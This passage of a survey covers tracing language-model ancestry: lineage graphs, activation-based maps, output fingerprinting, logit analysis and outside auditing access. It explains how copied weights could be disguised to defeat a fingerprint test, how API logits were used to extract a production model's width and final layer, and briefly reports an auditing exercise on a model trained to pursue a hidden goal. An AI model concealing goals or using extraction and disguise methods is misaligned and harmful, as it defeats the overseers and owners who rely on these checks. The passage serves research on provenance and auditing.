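Merging causes a different problem, because the new model has more than one parent. Chen and colleagues merged two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The merged model had a Trace score of 1.000 with each parent and with their common base, so the score showed which family the model came from but not which members were its parents. Horwitz and colleagues build trees that allow only one parent per model, although they also describe early work on identifying both parents of a merged model.

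*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding a set of ancestors instead of a single best match. The method tests whether the closest candidate is significantly closer to the target model than we would expect if all candidates were equally related to it. If so, it adds that candidate to the set and repeats the test on the rest. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. However, the method compares outputs rather than weights, and these ancestors were a parent and a grandparent, not two models that someone had merged.

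Finally, someone who copies a model's weights can disguise them. AWM's alignment step looks only for reorderings and sign flips, because other rotations would generally change the outputs of a model with ordinary normalisation weights. But they could multiply each set of normalisation weights into the matrices that follow it, replace those weights with 1s, and then apply any rotation to the residual stream without changing the outputs. This would probably defeat the alignment step. An investigator could instead fit a Procrustes rotation between the two models' token tables, and might be suspicious of normalisation weights that are all exactly 1.

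Researchers can test for each known way to disguise a model's weights without changing its outputs, but nobody has a complete list of these methods. A strong match from a well-calibrated test is good evidence of common ancestry, but if the owner had a reason to hide the model's origin, failing to find a match is much weaker evidence that the model is independent. In that case, a training record that others can check is more convincing than any comparison of the final weights.

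## What do maps of whole model populations show?

Researchers map model populations in two ways. A lineage graph has an arrow from each model to every model made from it, and a model's position on the page means little. A distance map has no arrows and places similar models close together. If developers fine-tune one copy of a base model for maths and another for law, the resulting models are siblings in a lineage graph but may be far apart on a distance map.

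### The Model Atlas

In 2025 Horwitz and colleagues proposed charting all the world's models in one lineage graph, the Model Atlas. Each node is a model, and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning, merging or quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory). A node can include the model's accuracy and licence, and an arrow can include the training data and settings. The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning no chain of arrows leads back to its start, because a model can't be its own ancestor. A merged model has more than one parent, so the graph isn't always a tree.

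Suppose developers fine-tune model A to make B and C, merge these into D, and quantize D to make E. If someone discovers private medical records in A's training data, the map's arrows lead from A to four other models that the records may also affect.

The team charted real models using a Hugging Face field in which uploaders can name a model's parent. For their experiments, they also filled in missing parents by hand in the 800 largest groups of linked models. Their main chart covers about 63,000 models in 28 separate groups, with more than 65,000 arrows. Software arranged the models for readability, so families shown side by side don't necessarily have similar weights.

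The atlas suggests that language model developers build on each other's work more than vision model developers do. Among more than 314,000 models, over 96% of the vision models were one step from a base model, compared with 55% of the language models. Over 5% of the language models were five or more steps away.

Quantized versions are common among language models but make up less than 0.15% of the vision models. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that vision models were not yet large enough to need quantization. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the image generator Flux had few quantized versions despite having 12 billion weights, more than the 8-billion-weight Llama. One of those versions had many downloads, though, which may be a sign of change. Developers almost never build on quantized models, as 99.4% of them had no recorded descendants.

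The use of LoRA adapters varies too. About half of the models made from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early image generator, used them, while developers working with the newer Flux and Llama 3 overwhelmingly use them. People who adapt image classifiers still mostly retrain all the weights.

Merging is about 35 times more common for language models than for vision models. Part of this difference could come from record-keeping, because the popular merging programs usually write the parents' names into the new model's documentation. If vision developers merge models by other means, many of their merges will be missing from the chart. Merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads, although Horwitz and colleagues point out that merging may not be the cause.

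### Predicting a score from a model's relatives

If related models perform alike, a model's place in the graph should help predict its benchmark score. Horwitz and colleagues tested this on a group of 17,500 models linked to Mistral-7B. Only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They predicted each model's score by averaging the scores of the nearest models with known scores. Distance was the number of arrows between two models, followed in either direction. If a model's parent scored 42 and two siblings scored 45 and 48, the prediction from these three neighbours would be 45.

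With five neighbours, the predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignores the graph. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.89. With only one neighbour, the average error was 3.2 points.

This is a large improvement for such a simple method, but the known scores are a weak point. The researchers used a language model with 7 billion weights to extract the scores from model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models, and it may have extracted some incorrectly. If a developer copied a parent model's card, including its scores, the two models would seem to perform alike even if they didn't. Fewer than 2% of the models had a score, so the result may not hold for the rest.

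The method is also poor at telling siblings apart. If two models share a parent and neither has children, they are equally far from every other model, so the method gives them nearly the same prediction. It could help someone narrow thousands of models down to a promising branch, but not choose the best model on that branch.

The graph can also help predict missing details, such as a model's licence. When Horwitz and colleagues guessed that a model had the most common licence among its siblings that had no children, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 49% when they guessed the most common licence overall. This method predicts the licence an uploader would declare, which the parent model's terms don't always allow.

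### How much of the population has documentation?

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, so a chart of 63,000 covers about 2% of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models on the site at the time of the study.

Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, so about a third had none. But the Model Atlas paper says that over 60% of models have no documentation, and elsewhere that over 50% have no card. A third is probably the better figure for missing cards, because Laufer and colleagues requested the card of every model. The 60% figure may refer to missing information about ancestry, since one of the sources cited for it, an earlier paper by Horwitz and colleagues, reports that over 60% of models lack this information. That is easier to reconcile with the finding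 that fewer than 30% of models name a parent.

A model can have a card without having useful documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with wording typical of automatically generated text.

They also compared models by their metadata, the short labels for things like task, language and licence. Siblings had more similar metadata than parents and children did, because developers tend to change the labels in the same direction, for example by listing only English for a model whose parent supports many languages. In weights, as noted earlier, siblings can be closer to their parent than to each other, so which models count as close depends on what the map measures.

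### Mapping models by how their activations shifted

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, built a distance map of fine-tuned language models from their activations. They give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same five prompts, which are versions of a standard instruction template with nothing specific filled in. For each prompt x, they take the final layer's activation at the last token, h(x), and subtract the base model's from the fine-tuned model's. A model's position is the average difference:

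position = the average over all prompts of [h_fine-tuned(x) − h_base(x)]

This is much like a task vector, but uses activations instead of weights. Empty prompts can work because a fine-tuned model sometimes produces text related to its speciality even when the prompt doesn't mention it. For example, one model trained on medical questions responded to the empty template with a remark about how patients had tolerated some medications.

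To test the map, the team fine-tuned 15 versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In each set, three models learned law, three maths, three medicine, three common sense and three coding. The team therefore knew which models belonged together and could measure how well the map grouped them, using the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Then

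silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a negative score means that a model is closer to another group than to its own. These are the averages for four ways of describing the models:

| Models described by | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| Shift in activations | 0.61 |
| Which 1% of weights changed most | 0.19 |
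| Text written in response to the same prompts | 0.09 |
| Adapter weights | −0.04 |

The activation shifts formed the five expected clusters for all three base models. The adapter weights did poorly, but this is not strong evidence against maps based on weights, because the team compared the adapters' stored pairs of matrices. Multiplying each pair first would give the actual change to the model and make the test fairer.

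The clusters may also reflect datasets rather than subjects. The three maths models all learned from different parts of GSM8K, and the three medical models from different parts of PubMedQA, so answer format alone could separate the groups on the map. In another test, the team used five sets of general instructions that differ in style as well as subject, and the activation shifts still separated them fairly well, with a score of 0.41. To show that the map captures subject matter, the team could train models on two maths datasets with different formats and check whether those models appear close together.

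The clusters persist through some changes in training. The score stayed at 0.62 when the models in a group were trained on different numbers of examples (100, 1,000 and 10,000), but fell to 0.38 when they had different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. Training a model on two subjects at once also produces a shift that roughly resembles the sum of the shifts from training on each subject separately. For maths and common sense, the combined shift had a similarity of 0.65 to that sum, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 to the individual shifts.

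The method works directly only for models with the same or nearly the same base. Models from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B still formed clusters on a common map, with a score of 0.39. Bases of different widths produce vectors of different lengths, so a common map has to use something else, such as the models' outputs. The mapmaker also has to know each model's base, and this information is missing for many public models.

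### Finding models, tracing flaws and following trends

People can use a distance map to search for a model even if the only documentation is the name of its base model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on 20 examples from a subject and looked for the nearest cluster, which was the right one in 13 of 15 cases.

But the closest models are not always the most useful. Xu and colleagues also used their map to choose adapters from a collection of about 200, which a program then combined to solve 26 difficult tasks. Choosing 20 adapters at random gave an average accuracy of 34.3%. Choosing the closest adapter and 19 random ones raised this to 36.3%, while choosing the 20 closest lowered it to 30.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect that similar adapters interfere with each other when combined.

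Lineage graphs are better for tracing inherited data or flaws. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined, so a model's own download count can badly understate how far a problem has spread. An arrow from a flawed model to a descendant is a reason to check the descendant, but later training may have removed the flaw.

Graphs also show how licences change from parent to child. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 parent–child links and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, mostly from restrictive licences, such as the one for Google's Gemma, to permissive ones, such as MIT. Gemma's licence requires developers to pass its terms on to anyone who receives a derived model, so some of these changes may break the parent's licence.

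Rankings of popular base models depend on what counts as a link to a base model. In March 2026 Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, but over 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". By summer the count of derived models had risen to 151,448, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. A comparison between Qwen and another family is fair only if it uses the same definition for both.

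### Who is missing from the map

Most links in these graphs come from what uploaders choose to declare, so a missing link doesn't mean that two models are unrelated. Weights can supply some of the missing links, and a method that also uses upload dates recovered 79% to 85% of them in three real Hugging Face families. Deleted models leave other gaps. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models were no longer on the site, including a version of Stable Diffusion that was still listed as the parent of 3,038 other models. They added it back to the graph by hand.

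Maps of model populations show popular models more fully than the rest. The atlas's pictures include only the 30% of models with the most downloads, and Laufer and colleagues found that models without recorded relatives were far more likely to lack a model card. This matters less for studying which models people use, because 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. It matters more for claims about how developers usually work, since 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads.

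The maps leave out private models, including those behind most commercial chatbots. They also miss many links between public and private models. An arrow in the Model Atlas represents a change to weights, so a public model trained on a closed model's answers has no arrow from that closed model.

### Clusters that exist only on the page

A distance map may have thousands of dimensions, but people usually view it in two, which can create false clusters or hide real ones. For example, models fine-tuned in unrelated ways from one base can all be about equally far apart, but in two dimensions at most three points can be the same distance from one another. If we place four such models at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 1.4 times as long as the sides, so some pairs misleadingly look closer than others. Conversely, two groups that differ only along a third direction will overlap if the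 picture leaves that direction out.

Xu and colleagues draw their maps with t-SNE, a method designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby. It doesn't reliably preserve the size of clusters or the distances between them, and with some settings it can show clusters in random data. These limits don't undermine their main result, because the silhouette scores measure clustering in the original vectors. When a study offers only a map, its clusters are only suggestive until someone measures them in the original space.

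## How far can a comparison get without the internals?

The strongest language models at the end of 2026 are closed, so most published comparisons of activations and weights use open-weight models. Anyone outside the company that made a closed model can compare it with another model only by using what its interface returns.

Outputs contain a lot of information about which models are related, but they don't determine what is inside a model. Two networks can produce the same image of a skull through different internal computations. Even if two language models make identical predictions, their final vectors can differ by a linear map. Someone without access to the internals can also test only a limited number of prompts.

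### Levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most:

| Access | What becomes possible to compare |
|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, mistakes, and the wording and meaning of responses |
| Probabilities of a few tokens | Which words each model ranks highest, including ones it rarely writes |
| Full logits | Complete predictions, the models' widths and part of their final layers |
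| Activations | Similarity matrices at every layer, and maps that carry directions between models |
| Weights | Ancestry, and how far further training has moved a model from its base |
| Training records | Data, random starts, and whether one model learned from another's answers |

Anyone with a model's weights and the code to run it can compute its activations and logits. But nobody can reconstruct its training records from the finished weights, which is why Upstage's training logs mattered in the dispute over Solar.

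Researchers call many methods "output-based", but these methods need different levels of access, and public interfaces don't always provide it.

### Family trees from single words

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. They give each model the same unfinished lines of text, let it continue each line many times, and record only the first token. Models that choose the same tokens about equally often count as close relatives. For one prompt, the similarity is

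S = Σ P₁(a)P₂(a) / √(Σ P₁(a)² · Σ P₂(a)²)

where P₁(a) and P₂(a) are how often the two models chose token a. If one model continues "The cat sat on the" with "mat" three times out of four and "sofa" once, and the other does the reverse, S is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. With many prompts, the sums run over all of them. The distance between the models is −log S, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a tree.

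The method uses 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model. This takes about a tenth as many tokens as running MMLU. If two models have different tokenizers, the method compares the first four characters instead of the first token.

Yax and colleagues built trees for 111 open and 45 closed models. For five models descended from Mistral-7B, the tree matched the developers' account of their ancestry when the prompts came from maths texts. With code prompts, the branches were right but the root was in the wrong place. The larger trees mostly grouped models by family. However, they mixed OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model together, and Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of the same web collection. Two models can therefore be close on the tree because they share training data, even if neither descends from the other. The algorithm also puts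 every model at the tip of a branch, including parents such as Mistral-7B.

PhyloLM needs only text, but the evaluator must control exactly what text the model continues. Chat services add hidden text to each prompt, so two services given the same prompt may be continuing different text. PhyloLM therefore treats only 14 of the 45 closed models as comparable with the open ones and draws a separate tree for the rest.

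### Comparing whole responses

In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare models by their complete responses. They give each model 600 prompts from six public datasets and use a text-embedding model to turn each response into a vector. They then join each model's 600 vectors end to end and compress the result with a random linear map, which approximately preserves the distances between models. The compressed vector is the model's "DNA". Adding a new model doesn't require recomputing the others.

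They tested whether these vectors show which models are related, using 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on most of the pairs reached an AUC of 0.992 on the rest, compared with 0.788 for a classifier that used PhyloLM's distances. AUC is the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, each test set had only about 33 pairs, and random pairs drawn from 305 models by 153 organisations are mostly easy to tell apart.

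The choice of prompts mattered surprisingly little. With the same embedding model, the AUC was 0.987 for 600 strings of random words and 0.979 for ordinary prompts.

Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten maths problems moved its vector by 0.69, and fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it by 0.80, so this distance is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Measuring the distance between two runs of the unchanged model would show how much of the 0.69 is noise.

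LLM DNA needs only text, so it could be applied to closed models, but all 305 models in the study were open. For instruction-tuned models, accuracy was usually a little higher without the formatting that chat services add, which users of a closed service often can't remove.

### Looking for inherited mistakes

Correct answers are weak evidence of ancestry because any good model gives them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for unusual wrong answers that a suspect model shares with a possible source:

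1. Give the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with its options in several orders.
2. Keep questions on which it consistently and confidently chooses the same wrong answer, and on which an unrelated model usually doesn't.
3. Give the best 40 questions to the suspect model and count how often it makes the same choice.

For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 such questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which the researchers treat as unrelated, matched the parent on 10, as we would expect from guessing among four options.

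On 770 pairs built from 56 models, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.52 to 0.67 for four earlier methods. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of related ones. The earlier methods scored lower because many comparisons used plain prompts for the source model and chat-formatted prompts for the suspect. When every model received plain prompts, one earlier method had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965), but Stemma still identified more related pairs at the 1% false-positive rate.

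A false-alarm rate of 1% is reasonable for checking one suspect model. But searching a collection of three million models at that rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

The suspect model only has to return text, but the evaluator needs the source model's logits to choose the questions. An outsider can therefore test whether a closed service comes from an open-weight model, but not whether an open-weight model comes from a closed one. The closed model's developer could run the second test. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has changed the suspect's answers to avoid detection.

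Qiu and colleagues' method for finding a set of ancestors can also use text. They tested it on models with at most 3 billion weights. Their guarantee, which holds as the number of prompts grows, limits the chance of missing a true ancestor.

### Maps that need probabilities

We can learn more from each prompt if the interface returns probabilities. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) maps 1,018 models using 10,000 fixed passages of about 970 bytes each. The researchers compute the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to each whole passage, without having the models generate any text, so each model is represented by a list of 10,000 numbers.

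If two models both fit a set of passages well, the variance of the differences between their log-probabilities for those passages is approximately twice their KL divergence. Suppose the log-probabilities for three passages are −100, −120 and −110 in one model and −104, −120 and −112 in another. The differences are 4, 0 and 2, with a variance of about 2.67, so the estimated KL divergence is about 1.33. If the second model's values were all exactly 2 lower than the first's, the variance would be zero. The estimate therefore depends on how probable the passages are relative to one another under each model, and ignores a constant gap between the models.

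Each model needs only one pass over the passages, so the computation grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs. The map also works across architectures. DeepSeek's ordinary 7B base model was closer to DeepSeek's 16B mixture-of-experts base model than to any other model, including its own chat version.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) extends the map to models partway through training and to predictions read from intermediate layers. Reading those predictions requires access to activations.

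Even the basic map requires the probability that a model assigns to a text the evaluator chose. An interface that returns only the model's own answers, or a few likely next tokens, doesn't provide this. So although the method is output-based, it is practical mainly for open-weight models.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares models using only the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest to continue an unfinished statement, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". It uses 250 such statements. The score is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in both lists, so two lists of 20 that share 10 tokens score 10/30, or 0.33. To correct for words that are common everywhere, it subtracts the average score for pairs of lists that come from different statements.

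| Relationship between the models | Average corrected score |
|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 0.35 |
| One fine-tuned from the other | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 0.25 |
| None documented | 0.17 |

The first two rows have only three pairs each, but they show that models trained separately on the same data can be as similar in their top tokens as a model and its fine-tuned version. A high score therefore can't distinguish copied weights from shared data, whereas the weight tests described earlier can.

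The scores in this table come from activations near the end of the network, which TokenPrint converts into token rankings. But TokenPrint can also tell families apart without activations. The AUC for separating families was 0.72 using activations a quarter of the way through the network, 0.86 using those near the end, and 0.90 using the final output. It was still 0.87 using only the five highest-ranked output tokens, so an interface that shows five ranked tokens would be enough. Some interfaces show less than that. DeepSeek-V3's public interface gave no probabilities, so TokenPrint had to estimate the model's preferences from repeated samples.

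### Different designs and distilled models

Output-based methods have a clear advantage when two models have different designs. Weight fingerprints such as AWM look for matching matrices, which such models may not have, but any two language models can continue the same sentence. TokenPrint compared the transformer Pythia with versions of the recurrent model RWKV trained on the same collection of text. The average corrected score between Pythia and RWKV at the output was 0.43, the same as between Pythia models of different sizes. Cerebras-GPT, which was trained on the same collection but with a different tokenizer, scored 0.35 against Pythia, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship.

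Outputs could also help detect distillation, where weight tests can't identify the teacher. In principle, a student's outputs could show traces of both its teacher and the model it started from.

TokenPrint was fairly good at identifying a model's base. For five models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the correct base was always among the two closest of 33 candidates, but it was the closest only once. In two of the other four cases, the instruction-tuned version of the same base was closer.

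The evidence for the teacher is much weaker. The researchers compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to build R1. A distilled Llama model agreed with V3's most common first token on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for the undistilled Llama. We would expect such a gap if some of the teacher's habits had passed to the student. But Qwen3-14B, which isn't one of the R1 students, agreed on 86%. As a group, the students did not agree with V3 significantly more often than the other models did (p = 0.13). Outputs can give a reason to suspect distillation, but a training record would be much better evidence.

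Chen and colleagues object that all such methods depend on the choice of prompts. This is not always a serious problem, since random prompts worked well for LLM DNA, but the hidden text in chat services is harder to avoid.

### What full logits reveal

Two groups showed independently in 2024 that full logits reveal something about a model's internals as well as its predictions. This is possible because, in the last step of the computation, a matrix turns a final vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers into a logit for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The logits therefore cannot all vary freely.

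If a model's final vector has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then its logits are h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The logits can be 2, 3 and 5, for example, but not 2, 3 and 4. Anyone who saw enough complete sets of logits would notice that the third is always the sum of the first two. They could conclude that the model has a width of 2 and that the third token's vector is the sum of the other two.

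Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) applied this idea to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They found that the model's width was at most about 4,600. They guessed 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and errors in the data would make the measured width too large.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole final matrix, up to symmetries, of two older OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048). The team reports that OpenAI confirmed their figure for GPT-3.5-turbo's width, which they agreed not to publish. The method probably can't be extended to earlier layers, because it works only for linear steps.

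The set of logits that a model can produce also works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested an output from one saved copy of Pythia-70m against several copies from different points in training, and it fitted only the copy that had produced it. An outsider could use this to detect an unannounced change to a company's model. If the outputs change but the set of possible logits doesn't, the company may have changed only its hidden prompt, or part of the model before the final matrix.

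This sensitivity makes the signature a poor test of ancestry. A match is strong evidence that two services use the same final matrix, but slight fine-tuning can remove the match.

### How providers responded

Carlini's team told the affected companies in December 2023 and gave them time to respond before publishing. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted how users could combine two features that the method relied on. The method is still possible but considerably more expensive. Anthropic had never offered one of the features, so its models were not vulnerable.

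Finlayson and colleagues think providers should consider leaving such access open. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy the model, and that the access lets customers check what they are paying for. They also warn that removing the features would harm legitimate uses, such as blocking unwanted words. Carlini's team instead concludes that companies should design interfaces with security in mind.

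Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different risks. Knowing one model's width may be of little use to a competitor, but a company can't easily predict what others will be able to extract from the same data with future methods. Restrictions that protect the final layer can also prevent outside researchers from making comparisons that need probabilities.

### What outside evaluators get

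Most outside evaluators still work with black-box access. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. With gradients, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make a model fail instead of guessing them. With activations, they can study how the model arrives at an answer. Fine-tuning the model lets them check for abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Casper and colleagues also recommended that auditors receive documents about training and deployment, and that they report what access they had.

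The main objections are that outsiders could learn a developer's architecture or steal its weights. The 2024 work on logits strengthens the first objection, since even an ordinary interface revealed more than its designers intended. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work without their own copy of the weights, either through a restricted interface or in a secure room at the company, under legal agreements that penalise leaks.

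In an exercise at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, failed. This supports Casper's argument, but one failure is little evidence, and the successful teams could search the training data as well as the model. The exercise also tested auditing methods on a specially trained model rather than independently auditing a commercial one.

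Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so access in the European Union no longer depends only on a developer's consent. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a provider that refuses.

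The article doesn't name weights or activations, though "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. It gives this power to the Commission, not to researchers. The Commission can use it to check whether a provider follows the rules when the provider's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risks. A comparison of two models' activations would have to serve one of these purposes.

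### Running the comparison at the developer's

A developer could also run an agreed comparison on its own machines and release only the result. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how similar a closed model is to an open-weight one. The evaluator supplies the probe set, the open model's activations and the code. The developer runs its model on the same inputs and returns the calibrated score for each pair of layers. The calculation itself takes little compute.

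The two sides would have to agree on what the developer returns. A full similarity matrix determines all the activation vectors up to a rotation or reflection, even though it contains no activations. If the probe set has more inputs than the model's width, the matrix also reveals that width, for much the same reason that full logits do. Lists of nearest neighbours reveal less, and a single score reveals less still.

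The evaluator also has to know that the developer used the right model. One check is to include prompts the evaluator has already sent to the public service and compare the outputs. This works only if the developer reproduces the service's hidden instructions and settings. Requiring the outputs to match would make it harder to substitute another model, but a match wouldn't prove that the weights are the same. A cryptographic proof, like the one that accompanies HuRef's fingerprints, could tie a result to a particular set of weights, but someone would still have to confirm that the public service uses those weights.

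The evaluator should also keep the probe set secret until the run, so that the developer can't prepare for it. The developer will want to inspect the code before it runs on the model, and to limit how many comparisons the evaluator can request, because many scores together could reveal information that a single score doesn't.

Comparing two closed models from rival companies is harder, because neither company will want to send its activations to the other. They would need a third party that both trust, or a way to compute the score without revealing either side's data. A simpler arrangement may be enough to test ancestry. Each developer could compare its own model's weights with those of a list of open-weight models while an inspector watches, then publish the scores.
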